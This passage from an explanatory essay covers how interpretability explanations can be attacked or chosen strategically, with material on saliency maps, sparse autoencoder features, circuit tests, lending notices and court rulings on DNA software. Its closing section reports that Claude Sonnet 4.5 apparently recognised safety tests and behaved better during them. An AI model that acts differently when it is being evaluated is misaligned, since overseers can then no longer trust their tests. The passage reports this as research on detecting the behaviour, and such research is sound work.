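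The cause is geometric. All the inputs with the same output form a surface, like a contour line on a map, and the gradient points at right angles to it. In a linear model the surface is flat, so the gradient is the same everywhere. Many networks set negative values to zero at each layer, which produces a surface of flat pieces joined at kinks, and a short move across a kink can change the gradient's direction a lot. The simple lender has one kink, where the two ratings are equal. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the gradient's direction changes by at most the surface's greatest curvature times the distance travelled along it. The number of inputs also matters, because tiny changes to thousands of pixels can add up to a large effect, as Ghorbani and colleagues showed for a simple network.

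Dombrowski and colleagues used their geometric analysis to develop a remedy, which calculates the explanation from a copy of the network with the kinks rounded off. More rounding lowers the proven limit on how far the explanation can move. This method recovered the original maps from manipulated pictures, and the smoothed explanations remained much harder to manipulate when the attack targeted them directly. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input (typically 10 to 50), has a similar effect. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a limit on SmoothGrad's sensitivity that falls as the noise increases and does not depend on the number of inputs. According to *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023), SHAP and other methods that work by removing inputs can also have guarantees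 if the model's output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input.

However, smoothing can make an explanation less accurate for the individual applicant. If we average the simple lender's gradient over noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the first applicant's explanation becomes (0.56, 0.44) and the second's becomes (0.44, 0.56). The ratio for this pair falls from 50 to less than 6. But the first applicant's explanation now gives utilisation nearly half of the total attribution, which is fairly accurate for nearby applicants but inaccurate for this one, whose score would not change if utilisation fell slightly.

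### One changed word and a sparse autoencoder

More recent attacks target the features of sparse autoencoders. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) replaced or added a single token (a word or part of one) in texts of roughly 5 to 30 tokens. They used gradients from Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models to pick promising tokens, tried them, kept the best and repeated the search. Afterwards, only about 20 to 30 per cent of the most active features were the same. When they tried to make the features match those of an unrelated text, the overlap nearly doubled. They could also switch more than 60 per cent of individually chosen features, and about 90 per cent when switching them off.

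Li and colleagues then checked whether the language model's own activations had changed as much. They trained probes to detect one broad property in each dataset, such as whether a request was harmful or a headline was about business. After the attacks, the probes missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often than before. The model therefore still encoded the broad topic when most of the listed features had changed. This is better evidence against the explanation than a changed saliency map alone, but it is not conclusive, because a probe for a broad topic cannot show whether finer details changed. For example, changing one word in a loan file, from "missed payments" to "made payments", should switch off a feature labelled "missed payments".

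In a milder test, another language model wrote 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. The overlap in active features fell to between 66 and 73 per cent, even though the synonyms weren't chosen to reduce it. None of the individually chosen features switched on or off. Most of the features chosen for switching off had been strongly active, so weakly active ones might be less stable. Still, an expert has firmer support for testifying that one strongly active feature was present than for presenting the whole list of active features as the model's representation of the application.

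### Searching for a case that the explanation gets wrong

A feature's label implies predictions that anyone with access to the model can test. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes two common faults in labels. A label can be too generic, such as "animals" for a neuron that responds only to dogs. A picture of a horse would show the error by leaving the neuron inactive. A label can also be too specific, such as "black cat" for a neuron that responds to all cats, and a picture of a white cat would show this by activating the neuron.

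*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features. One feature was labelled as web development instructions, but texts written to fit that label did not activate it. It responded instead to material about the programming language Dart. Another was labelled as third-person singular verbs, but sentences with such verbs did not activate it. It responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. The usual tests are easier for a label to pass because they often use random passages for comparison, as in *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), and random passages seldom include near misses. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses a language model to write near misses. For a feature that supposedly detects reasoning, the model writes text that contains no reasoning but might activate the feature, and rewordings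 of reasoning that might not activate it. The experimenters then measure the feature's response to each.

The corresponding search for circuits looks for inputs on which the circuit's output differs most from the full model's. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did this for three published circuits: one for the Mary and John task, one for naming a later year, and one for continuing the description of a Python function. Each test ran the circuit on one input and replaced the activations outside it with those from a second input. They measured error by the KL divergence, which is zero when the circuit's next-word probabilities match the model's. If the model is certain of a word, a divergence of 0.59 means that the circuit gives that word a probability of 55 per cent, and 8.83 means about 0.015 per cent.

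| Circuit | Second input | Mean | 99th percentile | Worst found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Mary and John | Any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Function description | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Function description | Any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later year | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Later year | Any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

"Matched" means that the two inputs differed only in ways the circuits' discoverers had allowed, such as in the names. Each row covers a million pairs. On matched pairs, the Mary and John circuit does well on average but fails on some ordinary sentences. In one, Brandon and Rachel have fun in a garden and Rachel gives a kiss to someone. The full model correctly continues with "Brandon", but the circuit continues with "Rachel". The circuit did badly more often on sentences about a kiss or a necklace than on others.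 The researchers suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic, which an average over all objects would hide.

The jump from 0.59 to 5.15 comes from a change of settings. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the free pairing by arguing that, under the published explanation, the model finds the recipient without using the object or the place, so replacing those should do no harm. That is a fair test of the explanation as stated. But Miller and colleagues' argument that each kind of ablation sets the circuit a different task also applies here, so an expert who quotes only 5.15 is partly reporting the choice of pairing. A large divergence also need not change the most likely answer, which was the same for the later-year circuit and the model in all ten of the circuit's worst cases with free pairing.

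A circuit may also fail on the inputs that a dispute is about. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) therefore measures agreement separately for the questions the model answers correctly and those it gets wrong. If the bank's model is right about 95 borrowers in 100, a circuit that matches it only on those 95 would agree with it 95 per cent of the time but explain none of its mistakes.

### What follows from a failure or a pass

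Suppose an expert for the applicant finds a reworded application that gets the same score and a different explanation. The argument against the explanation then runs as follows:

1. The two applications are nearly identical and received the same score.
2. The method named different main reasons for them.
3. A faithful method would name the same reasons for both.
4. So the method is unfaithful for at least one of them.

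The third premise is the weak one because it fails for the simple lender. The two applicants have the same score for different reasons, and the gradient is right about both. Ghorbani and colleagues make this point about their own attacks. They argue that the saliency map correctly measured the network's sensitivity at each input, before and after the change, so it was the network that was fragile. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* interprets the same attacks as evidence that the output does not determine the explanation, since two very different maps fit the same output equally well. Both interpretations can be right because they concern different questions. If the map is meant to show what a slight change to a pixel would do, the correct answer may differ between two pictures that look alike. But if a doctor uses it to find what in the picture shows the disease, the answer should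 not differ, so the map is unsuitable for that purpose.

The applicant's expert can settle which interpretation applies by checking the model directly, correcting the inquiries in both applications to see whether the effect on the score differs as the two explanations predict. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) runs a similar check before comparing autoencoder features on ordinary pictures and on pictures attacked to make an image classifier give wrong answers. With its activations passed through the autoencoder, the classifier was right on 86 to 99 per cent of the ordinary pictures, depending on the layer, and on 1 to 11 per cent of the attacked ones. The autoencoder had preserved the effect of the attack, so the changes in its features reflected a real change in the model.

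One counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) defines a claim as a set of conditions and a proposition that is supposed to hold for every input that meets them. A counterexample is an input that meets the conditions but makes the proposition false. If the bank's expert says that the circuit gives the same decision as the model on every application, a single genuine application on which they differ refutes the claim. A string of nonsense does not, because it is not an application. A single disagreement also would not refute the claim that they agree on 99 per cent of applications. The expert therefore has to state the conditions and any exceptions before the search for counterexamples begins. Otherwise, either side can change them afterwards to admit or exclude a counterexample.

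If the search finds nothing, the bank's expert may argue in the other direction:

1. We searched for an application on which the circuit and the model disagree.
2. We found none.
3. If there were one, we would have found it.
4. So there is none.

Here too, the argument depends mainly on the third premise, which is only as good as the search. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso sampled sentences at random from fixed templates, with only eight possible objects, and did not use an algorithm to search for bad cases. Random sampling works well for estimating how bad the worst few per cent of cases are. For example, with 95 per cent confidence, the largest divergence among 59 independent inputs is at least as large as the true 95th percentile. But random sampling cannot put an upper limit on the worst case. If the circuit fails on one application in ten million, a random sample of a million will miss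 the failure about 90 per cent of the time.

*Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) uses small logical programs to show how many examples it can take to rule out incorrect programs. The correct program accepts three numbers if the third is the sum of the other two. For each possible value of the first number, there is an incorrect program that accepts everything when the first number has that value and is correct otherwise. Ruling out all of these incorrect programs by example takes at least one example for each value, which is more than a million if the first number has 20 binary digits.

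Agreement on every available input does not single out one circuit, as the rival circuits counted by Méloux and colleagues show. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that language models can have such rivals too. Agreement on a single input is even weaker evidence, because a circuit that computes something quite different may happen to give the same value there, as *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out. If the circuit fails on the refused applicant's own file, that is a serious objection to using it in her case, but success on that file supports it only a little.

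An explanation can stay the same under every attack on the input and still be false. For example, a method that always answers "income" will give that answer however the input is changed, even if the model ignores income. A developer can also build a model so that its explanations mislead.

### What guarantees add and what they cost

A mathematical proof can remove the need to assume that the search would have found any failure. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) join the circuit and the full model into one network with a shared input. They then use software to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set amount anywhere in a region around chosen inputs. They applied this method to small image classifiers and compared the resulting circuits with circuits that had only been shown to match the model on sampled inputs.

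| Dataset | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region | Time, sampled | Time, proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB (road signs) | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

All of the proved circuits held, and they were only slightly larger than the sampled ones. Fifty minutes is a short time in a lawsuit. The main obstacle is model size. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current software cannot handle the largest models. The guarantee also covers only the regions around the chosen inputs, and outside those regions the circuit is as untested as any other.

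Other guarantees concern the method's settings. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, protect a circuit against changes to the examples used to find it. They repeatedly delete examples at random, run the search on what remains and count how often it includes each component. A component is in the circuit if the share of runs that include it exceeds a threshold τ, and out if the share that exclude it does. Otherwise the method abstains. If p is the chance of deleting each example, these decisions stay the same, with high confidence, for up to r additions, removals or substitutions of examples:

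r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With a threshold of 0.95 and a 90 per cent chance of deletion, r is log 0.55 / log 0.9 = 5.7, so the guarantee covers five changes. That is few for a dataset of 1,000 applications, but the guarantee holds for any five changes, including the most damaging. On language tasks, the certified circuits needed up to 80 per cent fewer connections than ordinary ones and performed at least as well. However, Anani and colleagues' method certifies only stability, so it will also certify a component that the search wrongly selects every time.

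For feature attribution, *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) guarantees that if an attacker changes the decision by altering a limited number of inputs, a provable minimum number of those inputs will appear among the most important ones in the explanation. This guarantee applies only to classifiers that take a vote over many random subsets of the inputs, so the bank would have to have built its model that way.

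In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use an explanation of how a model works to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. They trained 151 very small transformers to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They explained that the model attends most to the largest number and copies it. Running such a model on all 16.8 million possible inputs would prove how accurate it is, but a good explanation should give a shorter proof because it shows which cases can be handled together. The proof has to assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out.

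| Proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Use part of the explanation | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2^21 | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer calculations than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. The third is even shorter, but its explanation does not account for small irregularities in the weights. In the models, these mostly cancel out. Without an explanation of why they cancel, a proof must assume that they add up, and over many steps the assumed errors can grow until the proof guarantees almost nothing. Gross and colleagues see this as the main obstacle to shorter proofs of this kind.

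*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats this approach as a way to grade explanations for accuracy and simplicity together. The idea is attractive because a vague or false explanation will seldom yield a short proof with a strong result. A weak result is harder to interpret, because the grade depends partly on the skill of whoever writes the proof. The models with a proven accuracy of 70.2 per cent were right 99.92 per cent of the time, and without one algebraic refinement the same proof gave only 34.9 per cent. Researchers have since extended the approach to features from crosscoders, a relative of sparse autoencoders, but nobody has a proof of this kind for anything like the bank's model. Such a proof would establish how often the model is right, but not why it refused the applicant.

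### Reporting the result

A judge learns very little from the statement that an explanation withstood adversarial testing unless the report also describes the test. Li and colleagues' report is a good model. Their attack needed full access to the weights of the language model and the autoencoder. They limited it to one changed token, 10 to 30 rounds of search and a single graphics processor, and they say that looser limits would probably have allowed more damage. They defined success in advance for each kind of attack, as a fall in overlap or as a feature that switched on or off. They also reported that the attack failed to switch on the features that had been least active, probably because many of these never respond to anything.

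An expert who tests the bank's explanation should report the same details, along with every kind of attack she tried, how many applications she attacked and the worst failures she found. If she could only submit applications and read the scores, finding no failures is weak evidence that someone with the model's weights would find none either.

The share of attacks that succeed measures how often someone with a given level of access and budget can make an explanation fail on purpose, whereas the method's error rate measures how often its explanations are wrong about cases as they normally arise. The two figures can be very different. Suppose that one rewording in 1,000 changes the main reason given for a refusal. Someone who tries 3,000 independent rewordings of each application will find one that works for about 95 per cent of applicants, although an ordinary rewording almost never changes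 the reason. Conversely, a method that always gives "income" as the main reason has an attack success rate of zero, however high its error rate.

The refused applicant filled in her form without knowing how anyone would explain the result, so the ordinary error rate applies to her explanation. The attack rate matters if the bank uses the same feature or circuit to screen future applications for fraud, because some applicants will then have a reason to search for wording that gets past it.

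## When one side of a dispute supplies the explanation

In the refused applicant's dispute, the bank owns the model, chooses the interpretability method and writes the explanation. She has to rely on that explanation to decide whether to challenge the refusal. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that explanations produced after a decision cannot serve the law's purposes in this situation. They do not object to such explanations when everyone involved has the same goal, for example when engineers debug a model or a company develops a skin cancer tool with the doctors who will use it.

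Bordt and colleagues note that an applicant may want to know whether to trust the system, how to contest the decision or how to do better next time, and that a false explanation helps with none of these. But they argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, only many possible summaries of how its output depends on its inputs. Somebody has to choose a summary, and the bank has no incentive to choose one that would help the applicant win. It can pick whichever respectable explanation is hardest to contest, without lying or tampering with anything.

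### The bank's four choices

The most obvious choice available to the side supplying the explanation is which method to use. Bordt and colleagues trained a model on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied four explanation methods to its prediction for one person. SHAP attributed much of the prediction to age. DiCE, which looks for changes to the inputs that would reverse the decision, attributed most of it to capital gains.

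The bank also chooses the method's settings. LIME, for example, explains a decision using the model's behaviour near that case, and the analyst decides how near. Other methods look for the smallest change that would reverse a decision, and their answers depend on how "smallest" is defined. On a dataset that describes German loan applicants by 20 factors, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different changes of this kind for each person. All of them may be true, but the bank decides which ones to tell the applicant.

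The choice of model also affects the explanation. Many models are about equally accurate on real applicants but draw the boundary between approval and refusal in different places. On medical records of people with diabetes, two kinds of model made the same prediction for 94 per cent of patients, yet SHAP could give quite different explanations of the same prediction for the same patient, depending on the model. On the German loan data, fewer than half of the changes that reversed one model's decision also reversed the other's.

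This freedom also makes deliberate deception possible. Some methods test a model on artificial applicants who combine one person's details with another's, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. A bank could make its model produce unobjectionable results for these impossible applicants without changing any real decisions. Bordt and colleagues cite earlier work that manipulated LIME and SHAP explanations by exploiting the models' behaviour on unrealistic inputs. They add that an examiner might detect such an attack by reading the code, but would find it much harder to object to an ordinary choice between two accurate models.

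Finally, SHAP and some other methods compare the person with a reference dataset. In an artificial example with two groups of people, Bordt and colleagues explained one person's result twice, using the same model. The explanation attributed the result almost entirely to one factor when they compared the person with their own group, and almost entirely to the other when they compared the person with everyone. If the bank explains why it refused a woman's application by comparing her only with other women, SHAP will give her sex a score of zero even if the model penalises women heavily, because sex never varies in the comparison.

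### Two defensible notices for one refusal

The refused applicant's case shows how much can depend on the method alone. Suppose the bank refuses anyone who scores more than 6 points above the reference applicant, and she scored 9.5 points above.

| Factor | Attribution score | Fall in score if corrected alone | Points above the reference afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 | 6.5 | Refused |
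| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7 | Refused |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 | 5.5 | Approved |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 | 5.5 | Approved |

If the bank names the top two reasons by attribution score, its notice lists delinquency and inquiries. If it ranks reasons by the effect of a single correction, the notice lists short credit history and high utilisation. The two notices share no reasons, although they describe the same model, applicant and reference applicant.

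Suppose the utilisation figure is wrong because a card company reported an old balance. An applicant who receives the first notice checks her delinquency and inquiries, finds that both records are accurate and gives up. An applicant who receives the second notice disputes the balance and gets the loan. The bank could defend either notice in court, but it would prefer the first if it wanted to avoid complaints.

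### Objections to the argument

The methods disagree because they answer different questions. Whether this applicant would have got the loan with the right utilisation figure has a true answer, and so does the question of which factor has the largest attribution score against a stated reference. Bordt and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that there is no true reason to find. They acknowledge in a footnote that the methods answer different questions, and reply that this is their point, since the provider gets to choose the question.

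If that is the problem, a regulator could reduce it by deciding which question lenders must answer. A rule requiring lenders to report the effect of correcting each factor alone, measured against a prescribed reference, would have determined which of the two notices the applicant received. The bank could still choose among equally accurate models.

Bordt and colleagues also argue that explanations are redundant. To check whether an explanation matches the model, an examiner must be able to run the model on cases of her choice. Once she can do that, she should ignore the explanation and test the model for discrimination directly. With access to the source code and training data, she could catch tampering more easily, but she still could not tell which of several honest explanations was right.

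This is sound advice for an examiner, but most refused applicants don't have one and will only ever see the notice. A written explanation also commits the bank to a statement that somebody can test later. If the bank writes that utilisation made no difference, running the model once with a different figure can prove it false.

The experiments show that providers have this freedom, but not how often they abuse it. The experiments cover five standard public datasets and leave out circuits and probes. Some comparisons are pictures of individual cases, although the supplement shows the first few people in each test set rather than hand-picked ones. Providers would have similar freedom with circuits and probes, since Méloux and colleagues found that two reasonable settings could produce largely different circuits with almost the same error.

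### What lending law requires and what testers found

US lending law still requires a bank to give specific reasons for a refusal, but it lets the bank choose which question its explanation answers. The official interpretation of Regulation B sets no fixed number of reasons, but states that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. It does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In this example the bank could avoid the problem by naming all four factors, but if its model had hundreds of inputs, it would have to select which ones to name.

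The interpretation's suggested methods suit a traditional scorecard, which adds up points for each factor. On a scorecard, a factor's attribution score equals the effect of correcting that factor alone, if both calculations use the same reference applicant. The two results differ only when factors interact, as credit history and utilisation do here. Lenders who replace a scorecard with a more complex model can therefore choose between two calculations that give different results, a choice the drafters did not have to consider.

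FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, worked with researchers at Stanford to test whether explanation tools can meet this duty for complex models. Their study, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), compared tools from seven companies and several free ones on credit models of varying complexity. Some tools reliably identified factors that affected the model's prediction, even in complex models. No tool was best at every task, and the results depended on how people chose and used the tools.

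These results answer part of the sceptics' case by showing that a lender who wants to give accurate reasons can find a tool that helps. But the companies in the study had a strong incentive to make their tools perform well. A lender preparing for a lawsuit may have the opposite incentive, and the differences between tools give that lender more options.

### Letting the opponent choose the test cases

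An examiner who tests the system herself needs to know which tests to run. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022) proposes a procedure for criminal cases in which the prosecution relies on a program's output. Its main example is software that analyses mixtures of DNA from several people.

The proposal puts the defence in charge of the tests. Neutral bodies should evaluate software too, but only defence lawyers have a duty to look for flaws in the prosecution's evidence. They would need a working copy of the program, along with test data for which the right answers are known. Reading the source code without running the program can reveal programming mistakes, but not how often the program is wrong.

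Published validation studies cannot replace these tests, because a study's designers choose its test cases, which may not resemble the case in court. Abebe and colleagues imagine a program that analyses 99 per cent of DNA mixtures correctly and always gets the other 1 per cent wrong. Its overall accuracy would not make its result reliable for a defendant whose sample falls in that 1 per cent.

They therefore let the defence choose both a family of test sets, F, and a standard of performance, called a check. A program A passes if

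check(A, Q) = Pass for every test set Q in F

Abebe and colleagues give the example of a sample containing 100 to 200 picograms (trillionths of a gram) of DNA from two people, one of whom contributed two to four times as much as the other, analysed on a particular manufacturer's equipment. The defence could assemble three test sets of two-person mixtures, one matching the amount of DNA, one the equipment and one the proportions. The program has to pass on all three, so a good average does not make up for failing one. It also fails if there are too few samples of any one kind to measure its performance. Abebe and colleagues did not run this example on a real program.

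The same design would suit the applicant's dispute. Her expert could choose three groups of past applicants: those with short credit histories, those with high utilisation and those with both. The expert could then test whether the attribution scores predict the effect of single corrections to within half a point. The method might pass on the first two groups if few of their members had both problems. It would fail on the third if the joint effect were as large there as it is for her.

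A defence lawyer could abuse this freedom by choosing only known failures or many test sets. Even a sound program with a 5 per cent chance of failing each test would have a 64 per cent chance of failing at least one of 20 independent tests. Abebe and colleagues acknowledge that too large a family of tests would rule out all statistical software. They expect the rule that evidence must be relevant to limit the choice, but do not say how a judge should settle a disagreement about it.

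The larger obstacle is getting access to the software. Some vendors invoke trade secrets, and some refuse research licences to independent scientists. In one case, the maker of the DNA program TrueAllele at first offered to let the defence read the source code only on an iPad and take notes only by hand. Most defence lawyers also lack the technical training to test the software. Abebe and colleagues suggest ready-made testing tools, sworn statements by scientists about known weaknesses, and public money for technical staff in public defenders' offices.

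### How courts have treated DNA software

American courts have ruled on several of these questions in disputes over DNA software. None of these rulings concerned testimony based on SHAP, LIME, saliency maps or a model's internals, so they apply to the bank's expert only by analogy. The analogy is useful because DNA software is complex, its developers often testify for the side that uses it, and the other side wants to examine how it works.

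When several people touch an object, their DNA mixes, and an analyst often cannot tell by eye who contributed. Programs such as TrueAllele and STRmix calculate a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed DNA data if the suspect contributed, divided by the probability of the same data if an unrelated person contributed instead. A ratio of one million is strong evidence that the suspect's DNA is present, but it is not the probability that the suspect is guilty.

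In New York, prosecutors who accused Nick Hillary of strangling a 12-year-old boy tried a second program to analyze a DNA mixture from under the boy's fingernails. The state police laboratory could neither include nor exclude Hillary, and the first program, TrueAllele, gave an inconclusive result, according to the court's order in *People v. Hillary* (Catena, 2016). At the prosecution's request, the laboratory then sent its data to the New Zealand institute that makes the second program, STRmix. A prosecutor had told John Buckleton, one of STRmix's developers, that the DNA seemed consistent with the defendant and had asked for a statistic to support this. STRmix produced a result that the prosecution wanted to show the jury.

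STRmix needs settings that reflect the laboratory where the DNA was processed. The state police laboratory had never tested the program on its own samples, so Buckleton used data from other sources. He entered zero for the rate at which stray DNA fragments contaminate a sample, although a higher rate would have helped Hillary. He acknowledged that this was only the next best practice.

In the murder case against Oral Nicholas Hillary, Judge Felix Catena found that scientists generally accepted the DNA analysis program STRmix, but he excluded its result because the laboratory had not validated the program. He later acquitted Hillary. Cybergenetics, a rival developer, presents the case in *Hillary acquitted of Potsdam murder by New York judge* (2016) as proof that STRmix is inadequate, because the program's statistics changed with the choice of data. The summary on STRmix's *The People of the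 State of New York versus Oral Nicholas Hillary* begins with the finding that its method is generally accepted. The record supports both points, but each company published the one that suited its business.

#### Access to source code

In *State of New Jersey v. Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Appellate Division gave the defence much more access. Prosecutors had used TrueAllele to link Corey Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask after a fatal shooting. Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code, and the trial judge refused. The appeals court reversed that decision and held that a defendant who shows a particular need is entitled to the source code and development records of novel DNA software, under a confidentiality order.

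The court pointed to errors that such reviews had exposed. Outside experts had found significant mistakes in a breathalyser's code. Another review showed that a DNA program New York City had used in thousands of prosecutions did not work as intended. Reviewers had also found coding errors in STRmix that led to misleading results.

A federal appeals court took the opposite view of the same program in *United States v. Anderson* (Bove, 2026). Police had found a gun in a bag with Hunter Anderson's identity card. The state laboratory could not say whether his DNA was on the gun, but TrueAllele gave a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion. The court held that the defence did not need the source code because it could test the program without it. The defence had the algorithm, a log of changes to the code, a computer running TrueAllele and about 27,000 DNA profiles to try. Five other programs had given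 results similar to TrueAllele's, although TrueAllele's maker ran that comparison.

The disagreement is partly about who counts as the relevant scientific community. The New Jersey court included computer science among the disciplines that had to accept TrueAllele, which made the code relevant. Bove held that only specialists in forensic DNA counted. A similar question would arise over an attribution method. SHAP will look widely accepted if the relevant community is the analysts who use it in lending, but the bank's expert will have a harder time showing acceptance if the community includes researchers who study whether such methods are faithful.

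#### Error rates and developers' own studies

Federal appeals judges have also relied on studies by a program's developers. In *United States v. Gissantaner* (Sutton, 2021), STRmix had attributed 7 per cent of the DNA on a gun (eight or nine cells) to Daniel Gissantaner, with a likelihood ratio of 49 million. According to Duke Law (2020), the trial judge had excluded this result mainly because the police laboratory had not properly validated the software for a sample this complex.

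The appeals court reversed the exclusion. Judge Jeffrey Sutton held that a method has to be testable, and that the jury should usually decide whether the tests were good enough. Peer review does not require independent authors, because the reviewers are independent. More than 50 peer-reviewed articles had covered STRmix, and at least two came from people with no connection to its development. The laboratory had tested mixtures with even smaller contributions than Gissantaner's, which distinguishes the case from Hillary's, where the laboratory had done no such tests.

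The ruling also cites an error rate from a study using DNA from 300,000 people who had not contributed to a mixture. STRmix correctly excluded them 99.1 per cent of the time, which gives a false positive rate of 0.9 per cent, or about 2,700 people if each is counted once. Most of the false positives had low likelihood ratios, so the rate for a ratio of 49 million should be much lower.

In Anderson's case, the government cited 42 validation studies. Eight were peer-reviewed, and the government's expert, who founded the company that makes TrueAllele, co-wrote seven of those. Bove treated this as a matter for cross-examination. The expert relied partly on *TrueAllele Casework on Virginia DNA Mixture Evidence* (Perlin, Dormer and colleagues, 2014), which studied evidence from 72 criminal cases. The court took a false positive rate of 0.005 per cent, or 1 in 20,000, from that study. For a likelihood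 ratio as high as Anderson's, the expert estimated a rate of about 1 in 146 trillion.

That last figure must come from a statistical model of how errors become rarer as the ratio rises, so it is only as good as that model. Supporting it by counting mistakes would take about 438 trillion comparisons without an error, even at 95 per cent confidence. The figure also cannot include ordinary human mistakes, such as mixing up two samples, which surely happen more often than once in 146 trillion cases. The 1 in 20,000 figure is closer to what forensic reformers mean by an error rate.

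Other courts have admitted this kind of evidence. In *People v. Wakefield* (DiFiore, 2022), New York's highest court upheld a ruling that TrueAllele's approach was generally accepted. In March 2025, a New Jersey Superior Court trial judge refused to exclude STRmix results in *State of New Jersey v. Caneiro* (2025).

The bank's expert could cite the federal rulings to argue that a method needs only to be testable, that the developer's own studies count, and that remaining doubts are for the jury. A judge could still admit DNA software and exclude an attribution without being inconsistent, because laboratories can mix DNA from known people and count the software's mistakes. The equivalent test for an attribution uses a model with a deliberately planted reason for its decisions, and error rates from such models do not carry over reliably to ordinary ones.

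The applicant could not simply rely on Pickett, because that decision rests on the rights of people facing criminal charges. In a civil suit she could use the ordinary disclosure rules, which allow a judge to order the bank to hand over relevant material on confidential terms. Anderson suggests she first ask to run the model on applications of her choice, which would let her test most claims about its behaviour without reading its code.

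### Models simple enough to read

A bank could avoid much of this argument by using a model that needs no separate explanation. In *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024), law professor Brandon Garrett and computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argue for such models in criminal justice. They argue that judges have tolerated secrecy because they assume opaque systems are more accurate, and that research does not support this assumption. Criminal justice data contain many errors, and people who can read a model can more easily notice when an error has affected a result. Garrett and Rudin would therefore require the government to justify any system that lawyers, judges and jurors cannot understand.

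Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that some US courts use to assess a defendant's risk of reoffending. A short list of rules based on age, sex and number of past offences predicts new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. A defendant can check those rules by hand and point out any error in the number of past offences.

The usual reply is that simple models are less accurate, which harms people when a lender refuses them a loan they would have repaid. Bordt and colleagues' experiments give an idea of how much less accurate, although they were not designed to measure this. On the German loan data, logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors much as a scorecard does, was right for 74 per cent of applicants, while a more complex model was right for 76 per cent. On the diabetes data, the figures were 71 and 74 per cent. Two extra mistakes per 100 loan applicants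 would matter to a large lender and to the people affected, but the German dataset covers only 1,000 people, so a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

These comparisons also use data already arranged in columns. Nobody has a short list of rules that handles a free-text application or an X-ray as well as a large neural network does. The bank could use a language model to extract facts from the application and a scorecard to make the decision, so that an applicant could at least check the extracted facts. The bank would lose anything else the model had picked up from the text, which might include useful information about her finances or clues to her sex.

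A readable model can include interactions. The bank's scorecard could state that a short credit history and high utilisation together add 4 points, and that neither adds anything alone. One method would still attribute 2 points to each factor and the other 4, but the applicant would need neither method. She could read the rule, see that correcting the utilisation figure would remove all 4 points, and dispute the card company's report.

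A bank that used a readable scorecard would still choose which one, and it might have several that were equally accurate but treated the same applicant differently. Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to be harder to manipulate than explanations of opaque ones, but they knew of no research testing this when the two sides have opposing interests. A scorecard can also include a postcode that acts as a proxy for race. Everyone can see that the postcode affects the score, but finding out whether it is a proxy requires data on the people who live there.

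## Interpretability findings in safety assessments and scientific discovery

When an AI company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document that describes the tests it ran and their results. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now uses these documents to report how the model behaved and also what it found inside the network. No judge decides whether such findings are sound enough to use, as one would in court, and most readers cannot check them because they do not have the model's weights.

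### Did the model recognise the test?

A safety test shows little about ordinary use if the model recognises the test and behaves better as a result. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour (behaviour its developers do not want) and found that the rate had fallen to 0 per cent. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) attributes this fall to the model's improved ability to recognise tests. Anthropic's interpretability researchers found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to this recognition. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

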